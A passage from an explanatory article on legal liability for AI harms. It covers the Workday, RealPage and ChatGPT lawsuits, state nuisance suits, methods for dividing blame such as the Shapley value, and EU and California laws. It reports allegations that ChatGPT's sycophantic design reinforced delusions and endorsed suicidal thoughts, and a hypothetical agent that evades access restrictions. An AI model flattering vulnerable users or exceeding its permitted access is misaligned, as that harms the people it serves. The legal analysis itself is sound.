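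Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. If a feature raised the rejection rate from 90% to 95%, most applicants to both groups of employers would still report rejection or silence. Comparing the two groups' rejection rates would be much more useful, provided the comparison accounted for other differences between the employers.

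The applicants' evidence also has gaps, if Workday describes it correctly. Their expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include ages. If Lin breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, but the applicants have argued that this is unrealistic.

### RealPage and rental prices

In the lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, tenants allege that landlords who should have been competing kept rents artificially high by handing their pricing to one algorithm. The defendants say that each landlord could accept or reject the software's recommendations. The tenants reply that RealPage pressed landlords to follow them.

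This dispute also affects whether tenants can sue as a group. If landlords nearly always followed the software, one analysis of its prices could cover most tenants. If they often ignored it, a court may have to look at each landlord separately.

Specific causation would usually be easier to prove here than for depression. If the scheme raised rents throughout a city, nearly every tenant paid too much, and economists could estimate by how much. The alleged harm also depends on interaction between landlords, because one who raised rents alone would risk losing tenants to competitors. The US Justice Department had brought its own case against RealPage and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025, but a settlement is not a finding that the company broke the law.

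### Design defect and the ChatGPT cases

A single car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake has a manufacturing defect, while weak brakes on every car of that model are a *design defect*. In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design's risks outweighed its benefits. Since every instance of an AI model has the same weights, evidence about the design can support everyone's claim, but each claimant still has to prove that the defect caused their own injury.

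In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). They include suits originally filed in Los Angeles and San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Coordination lets one court manage related suits together, but each claimant keeps a separate case, unlike in a class action.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases in the motion for coordination. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the claimants allege ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. These are still allegations, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product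 Liability Claims* notes that coordination does not address the merits. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that claimants filed three more suits in San Francisco in October.

An early dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict product liability normally covers products, not services. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI also told a Florida federal court in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

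The claimants can cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in 2025 let design-defect claims about a companion chatbot proceed. But the case settled before a decision on the merits, and lawyers disagree about how much it established. National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq describes that question as still open.

Losing this argument would not necessarily end the cases. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns another death, claims negligence as well as strict liability. The claimant must prove that OpenAI was careless to win on negligence, but not on strict liability, which concerns the condition of the product.

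Developers may also argue that there is no specific design to condemn, because nobody can trace a harmful answer to a particular piece of programming. But claimants might be able to prove a defect without explaining how the weights produce it. If two versions of a model receive the same conversations and one endorses delusions far more often, that is evidence both of a problem and of a safer alternative. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, an obvious version to compare would be the one OpenAI restored. Claimants who object to GPT-4o as a whole would need a different comparison.

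OpenAI's defence on causation is clearest in the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this. Its filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards, but it has acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

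Data about other users can help with some of these questions. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable now. But OpenAI published the estimate after the Raines had sued, so their lawyers would need older records to show what the company knew when Adam was using ChatGPT. Data about other users also can't show whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

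Even two deaths in the same home may have different causes. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. Seeborg did not decide whether it caused either death.

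### Public nuisance and the state suits

A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the right to clean water or an unobstructed road. A government that sues over a polluted river can ask the court to make the polluter stop and clean up, without having to identify everyone who became ill. It can leave those people to bring their own claims.

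On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Geo News (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of creating a public nuisance by exposing residents to health and safety risks, and of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They are seeking changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young people who were harmed. The states have not proved these claims in court.

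The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. But each state sued in its own court, so eight judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

The consumer protection claims avoid much of the problem of unknown victims. If OpenAI made the same false statement about safety to everyone, a state can often obtain penalties without proving that the statement injured any particular person.

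The nuisance claims are less certain, because it isn't obvious that many private injuries add up to a public one. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to 10,000 residents in separate conversations, OpenAI can argue that each has a private claim and that no shared right is involved. Interaction harm would fit nuisance better. When a navigation assistant jams a side road, for example, it obstructs everyone who needs the road, including people who have never used the assistant.

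Courts have also resisted using nuisance law against companies that sell lawful products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling them. Other states define nuisance differently, so that decision doesn't settle the claims against OpenAI.

Even in a state that allows the theory, the attorney general would need to show that ChatGPT contributed to the danger. Population data is much better suited to this question than to an individual's claim. If a group-level trial showed that a chatbot had caused 500 extra mental health crises in a state, the attorney general could use that result without knowing who suffered them.

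### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest precedent to have reached a verdict is a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. The case was a *bellwether* trial, in which one case from a large group goes first to show how juries respond to the evidence. The result doesn't bind the other claimants.

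On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies had relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Mondaq reports that the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the claimant regardless of the content on the platform. The claimant could therefore win without showing that Meta was responsible for anyone's posts. The judge rejected the companies' free-speech argument under the First Amendment on similar grounds. Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

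Section 230 is likely to help AI companies less, because a chatbot writes its own answers. But the distinction between design and content, which helped the claimant in the social media case, is harder to apply to a chatbot. A jury can consider how Instagram keeps people scrolling without judging any particular post. A sycophantic chatbot's design allegedly does its damage through the words of its answers. OpenAI could argue that a claim about sycophancy is really a claim about speech, and courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output.

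The jury also had one identified claimant and evidence about that person's life, so it didn't have to decide how many other users the companies had harmed or who they were. The verdict supports the idea that a jury can blame a design shared by millions of users, but it is little help to a claimant whose only evidence of causation is statistical.

Bellwether trials can still help such people indirectly by leading to a settlement. In 2007 the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims that its painkiller Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes. The settlement awarded points for factors such as how long someone had taken the drug, and reduced them for other risks such as smoking. People with weaker evidence of causation could therefore receive smaller payments instead of nothing, much as they would under proportional liability. A similar settlement over a chatbot could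 use transcripts and hours of use, but it would normally pay only people who had made a claim.

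## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models and runs the product, so people suing over ChatGPT don't have to show which role caused the harm. When one company trains the model and another builds the product, a court or regulator also has to divide responsibility between them, and sometimes users share it.

In a hypothetical case, a health company builds a medicines adviser on another company's model. The model sometimes overlooks dangerous drug combinations, and the health company has told it to answer in one sentence, which leaves little room for warnings. In a year, the flaw and the instruction together injure 100 users. The flaw alone would have injured 40, and the instruction alone 10.

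### Grounds for a share

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four meanings of "responsible" in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*. A party is causally responsible if it was one of the causes, and it has role responsibility for the tasks and duties that come with its position. It is legally liable if the law can punish it or make it pay. It is morally responsible if it caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. It is to blame only if it also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

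So causing a harm does not by itself determine who should be held responsible for it. At least five considerations could justify assigning a party a larger share of responsibility, and they support different divisions in the case of the medicines adviser.

| Ground | What it suggests here | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Mostly the developer, since fixing the flaw would prevent 90 injuries and deleting the instruction 60 | The two figures add up to 150 |
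| Control | Each company answers for what it can change | A company can escape by giving up control |
| Knowledge | The developer knows about other products, and the health company knows its own instruction | A company can avoid finding out |
| Benefit | Whichever company earns more from the adviser | Earnings are a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm |
| Ability to prevent or repair | The health company has the quickest remedy, and the developer has the widest | The burden may fall on a company that did nothing wrong |

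The difficulty with control comes from agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a warning that if liability depends on how much control a company has over its AI, the company can avoid liability by failing to control it. California's AB 316 rules out one form of this excuse. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

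Kolt would instead divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would consider what information each party had (such as safety test results), whether it could change the AI's design or operation, and how much money and expertise it had.

Judging which party is better able to prevent harm can require facts that only one party knows. Suppose deleting the instruction costs the health company $600 and prevents 60 injuries, or $10 per injury, while retraining the model costs the developer $900,000 and prevents 90, or $10,000 per injury. On these figures, the health company should act first. But if 500 other products use the same model and the flaw injures 40 people in each, retraining prevents 20,090 injuries at about $45 each. The health company can't work this out from its own users. The developer may be able to see the injuries across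 all the products, but without reading the health company's instruction it won't know why this product injures two and a half times as many people as each of the others.

Porter and colleagues consider a role appropriate only if its duties are clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with the party's other duties. A contract that required every deployer to monitor all harm from the model would fail this test, because no deployer can see all of it. A contract that required the developer to check every deployer's instructions might also fail if there were a hundred thousand deployers.

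A deployer can sometimes see a pattern of harm that individual victims can't. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an algorithm that allegedly denied care to elderly patients. The families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the allegation is true, the company knew the denials were usually wrong, while each patient knew only about their own.

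Roman law offers a precedent for basing liability on benefit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that a master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's dealings up to the value of the fund, but fully liable for dealings he had ordered. A similar limit for AI would leave many victims uncompensated, because a product that earns very little can injure many people.

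### The Shapley value

The 90 and the 60 add up to 150 because both figures include the 50 injuries that required both the flaw and the instruction. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this double counting. Calculating it involves adding the parties one at a time, recording how much each increases the total, and averaging each party's increases over every possible order.

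| Order | Added by the flaw | Added by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw first | 40 | 60 |
| Instruction first | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 65 | 35 |

The developer's share is therefore 65 injuries and the health company's is 35. For $n$ parties, if $v(S)$ is the harm when only the parties in group $S$ contribute, party $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \text{ without } i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

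The shares always add up to the total. With two parties, each bears the harm it would have caused alone plus half of the harm that required both. Splitting those 50 injuries equally is a convention, and no experiment could show that it is correct.

The calculation leaves out fault and knowledge. The developer's share is 65 whether it hid the flaw or spent years looking for it, and the health company's is 35 whether or not anyone had warned it.

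The shares also depend on the baseline. The figure of 40 is based on the assumption that the health company would have used ordinary instructions without its one-sentence rule. If the baseline is instead a warning displayed with every answer, because the company should have provided one, and the flaw would then have injured only 10 people, the shares become 50 and 50, even though the model and the 100 injuries are the same.

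The shares also depend on which parties we count. Nobody would have been injured if nobody had used the adviser, so we could count the users as a third party. The shares would then be 36⅔ for the developer, 21⅔ for the health company and 41⅔ for the users. The victims would bear the largest share for using the product as intended.

### When users should bear a share

Under existing law, as Killoran and Park describe it, developers face product liability, deployers face negligence claims, and users may be contributorily negligent. But the person nearest to an accident is often easier to blame than the people who designed the system. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but investigators also documented serious engineering failures, and only the driver was held criminally liable. Researchers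 call someone in this position a "liability sink" or a "moral crumple zone".

Mukherjee and Chang compare two users of an imaginary research agent, CreatorBot, which creates other agents that copy protected material. One user asks for a report on market trends, never learns that the other agents exist, and bears little responsibility. The other tells CreatorBot to get past a competitor's access restrictions and bears a lot of responsibility, though the developer may share it if its safeguards were easy to defeat.

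By this standard, a user who tricks the medicines adviser into explaining how to poison somebody has done something wrong, but a user who trusts its answer has not.

### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* tries to account for knowledge when scoring responsibility. The scores in its table, which it calls a "responsibility tensor", start from a party's causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm given what happened minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised. This contribution counts only if a reasonably informed party in the same role could have foreseen the harm.

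Each party's share of responsibility must be proportional to its foreseeable contribution to the harm, and no party that made a foreseeable contribution can have a share of zero. These shares, together with a residual share for institutions, must add up to 1. The residual falls on institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes, but failed to do so.

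If both companies could have foreseen the injuries and institutions bear no responsibility, the contributions of 90 and 60 give shares of 60% and 40%. These differ from the Shapley shares because the tensor measures only what each party adds when the other is already present. This is a problem if the flaw alone or the instruction alone would have injured all 100 people. Removing either one would then prevent no injuries, so both contributions would be zero, whereas the Shapley value would assign 50 injuries to each company.

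Porter and colleagues suggest a test of causation that handles such cases better. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Both faults count as causes, but the test doesn't measure how much each contributed.

The three rules also don't determine the size of the residual. Shares of 60% and 40%, with nothing left for institutions, satisfy them, and so do shares of 30% and 20%, with 50% left for institutions. If the health company couldn't have foreseen the harm, its share is zero, but under the rules the share it would otherwise have had could go to the developer, to institutions or to both.

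Filling in the table requires a lot of records:

- a map, made before deployment, of how the parties, models and tools depend on one another;
- a structured log of each step, including tool use and permissions, that investigators can replay with one part changed;
- evidence of what each party knew or should have known;
- the weight that the parties agreed to give each dimension of responsibility.

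The researchers tested part of this with software that monitors AI agents and predicts which runs will fail. In one web-browsing test, the software estimated a 51% risk of failure after the agent entered a misdirected search query about a quarter of the way through a run. The researchers attribute the query to a tool developer who hadn't specified what the tool should retrieve. But a prediction of failure doesn't show that the run would have succeeded with better limits, or that the tool developer was responsible for setting them.

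### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for courts that concentrates on fault. An AI can't be a defendant, but its design can be evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and tried to prevent. They call these features its "operational agency" and look for them in three kinds of record:

- *Goals*, found in the objective the developer trained the AI to pursue and in the data used to adapt it, are evidence of intent.
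- *Predictions*, found in risk logs and in reports by testers who tried to make the AI misbehave, are evidence of what the developer could foresee.
- *Safeguards*, found in design documents and the history of changes to the code, are evidence of how much care the developer took.

A court would draw a graph linking the companies, people and AI systems involved, and mark each link as heavy, moderate or light. In the CreatorBot example, the developer's link is heavy because it rewarded the agent for collecting data quickly, ignored logged warnings about copyright, and relied on a simple list of blocked sites when a better filter was available.

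These marks can't be converted directly into percentages. Mukherjee and Chang also leave ordinary law to determine whether the AI caused the injury and how much the injury was worth. Their proposal and the Shapley value therefore cover different parts of the problem. For example, an email showing that the medicines adviser's developer knew about the flaw would make the developer's link heavier but leave its Shapley share at 65.

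A developer might stop testing or logging so that no warnings exist, but Mukherjee and Chang can reply that the law already treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. A more serious problem is their suggestion that a developer should be treated as knowing the risks reflected in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has been trained on descriptions of almost every known danger. Taken literally, their suggestion would leave developers with very little of the protection they promise against liability for unforeseeable harm.

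### Harms visible only in total

The tensor can handle some harms that nobody could detect in a single conversation, but only with data from outside that conversation. In the earlier example of an update that injures one user in a million, the definition of causal contribution covers the total harm because the small contributions to each user's risk can be added up. But somebody has to estimate that small probability using data from many users. The monitor in the web-browsing test flagged risks of 34% or more, so a monitor with that threshold would never flag the update.

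Interaction harm is harder to attribute because the log has to cover everyone involved. If 5,000 drivers block a side road and they used several companies' apps, there may be no such log. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* acknowledges that its main method also misses gradual harms, such as people losing the habit of choosing for themselves. Measuring these would require comparing the beliefs and choices of a whole population of users with what they would have been without the system, which the paper leaves to future research.

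Operational agency can use population data once someone has collected it. One of Mukherjee and Chang's cases is ShotSpotter, which alerts police to gunfire. Chicago's inspector general found that only 9.1% of police responses to its alerts produced documented evidence of a gun-related offence. Mukherjee and Chang treat this as evidence that the vendor and the city should have known the alerts were unreliable, though the vendor disputes the inspector's methods. No one could have learned that rate from a single arrest, and the proposal would not have required anyone to calculate it.

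The method has also been applied to RealPage's rent software. One company designed the software that allegedly coordinated the landlords, so a court can examine that company's goals and records. When no company designed the coordination and nobody could have foreseen it, no one is at fault under the method, and the victims bear the loss.

### Should the developer be liable by default?

The argument for making the developer liable is strongest when the same fault appears in many products. The developer can change every copy, is often the only party that can see the whole pattern, and usually has more money than its customers. Victims would also have one company to sue instead of 501. There are three main objections.

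A developer shouldn't be liable whenever a determined user defeats good safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang agree, but point out that manufacturers must design against misuse they can reasonably foresee. One court held Goodyear liable for a high-speed crash because the company could have foreseen that someone would drive a sports car faster than the 85 mph its tyres were rated for. With 100 million users, some attempts at misuse are practically certain, so a court should ask whether affordable safeguards would have stopped more of them, and not only whether the developer could have predicted the attempt.

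A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor or recall every copy, and other people can remove the safeguards. But exempting the developer from all responsibility would reward it for giving up control, the problem that Kolt identifies. A fairer approach would judge the developer on its testing and design before release, and hold people who modify the model responsible for their changes.

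Making a developer pay for every injury its system causes can shut down a service that prevents more injuries than it causes. Suppose an AI adviser causes 100 injuries a year but prevents 400, and each injury costs $60,000. A developer that paid for all 100 would owe $6 million. If it earned only $2 million from the service, it would probably close it, and injuries would rise by 300 a year. A rule based on defective design could limit the developer's liability to injuries that a feasible, safer design would have prevented. If 20 of the 100 injuries met that test, the developer would owe $1.2 million and could keep the service open.

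Strict standards could also drive away the most careful developers. Kolt warns that if the law sets a higher standard for specialised AI agents than for general ones, large companies may refuse to build agents for fields such as medicine and leave the work to companies with fewer resources.

A reasonable default is to hold the developer responsible for the rate of harm common to many products, and each deployer responsible for the extra harm in its own product. For the medicines adviser, this would make the developer responsible for 40 injuries and the health company for 60, almost the reverse of the Shapley shares. The 60 include injuries that would not have happened without both the developer's flaw and the health company's instruction. Holding the health company responsible for all 60 is fair if it knew about the flaw when it wrote the instruction, but not if the developer had hidden the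 flaw.

### Duties before harm occurs

Several laws impose duties before anyone is injured or make it easier to sue afterwards. None of the laws below requires a company to count the total harm its model does across all deployments, though the EU AI Act comes closest.

A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. The Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models and can spread at scale along the chain of companies using them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can designate others, partly based on how many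 businesses and people use them.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, secure it against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

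Assessing a risk across the EU should involve estimating how many people it could affect. But the Act doesn't specify a harm rate, a denominator or a baseline. Incident reports record individual events, and a fault that slightly raises the rate of depression might never produce an event that anyone would report.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, but the harm from unfair pay advice would not normally qualify, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination.

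If the developer and the deployer are both liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then settle their shares under national law. A split such as 65 to 35 would change what the companies owe each other but not how much the injured person receives.

The directive also has courts presume certain facts unless the defendant rebuts them. A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

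These presumptions would help someone injured by a one-sentence answer about medicines. They might help less in the earlier example of depression, where five in six of the affected users would have become ill even without the chatbot. A developer could use that figure to rebut the presumption of causation in each user's case. The directive doesn't require anyone to produce such figures in advance, and a company that never collected them has none to disclose. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* also mentions a presumption of fault in an EU AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew that proposed directive in 2025.

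California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 100 people in separate conversations, the deaths would fall outside this definition because they would not result from a single incident.

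Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count does not measure harm, since a higher number could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing it.
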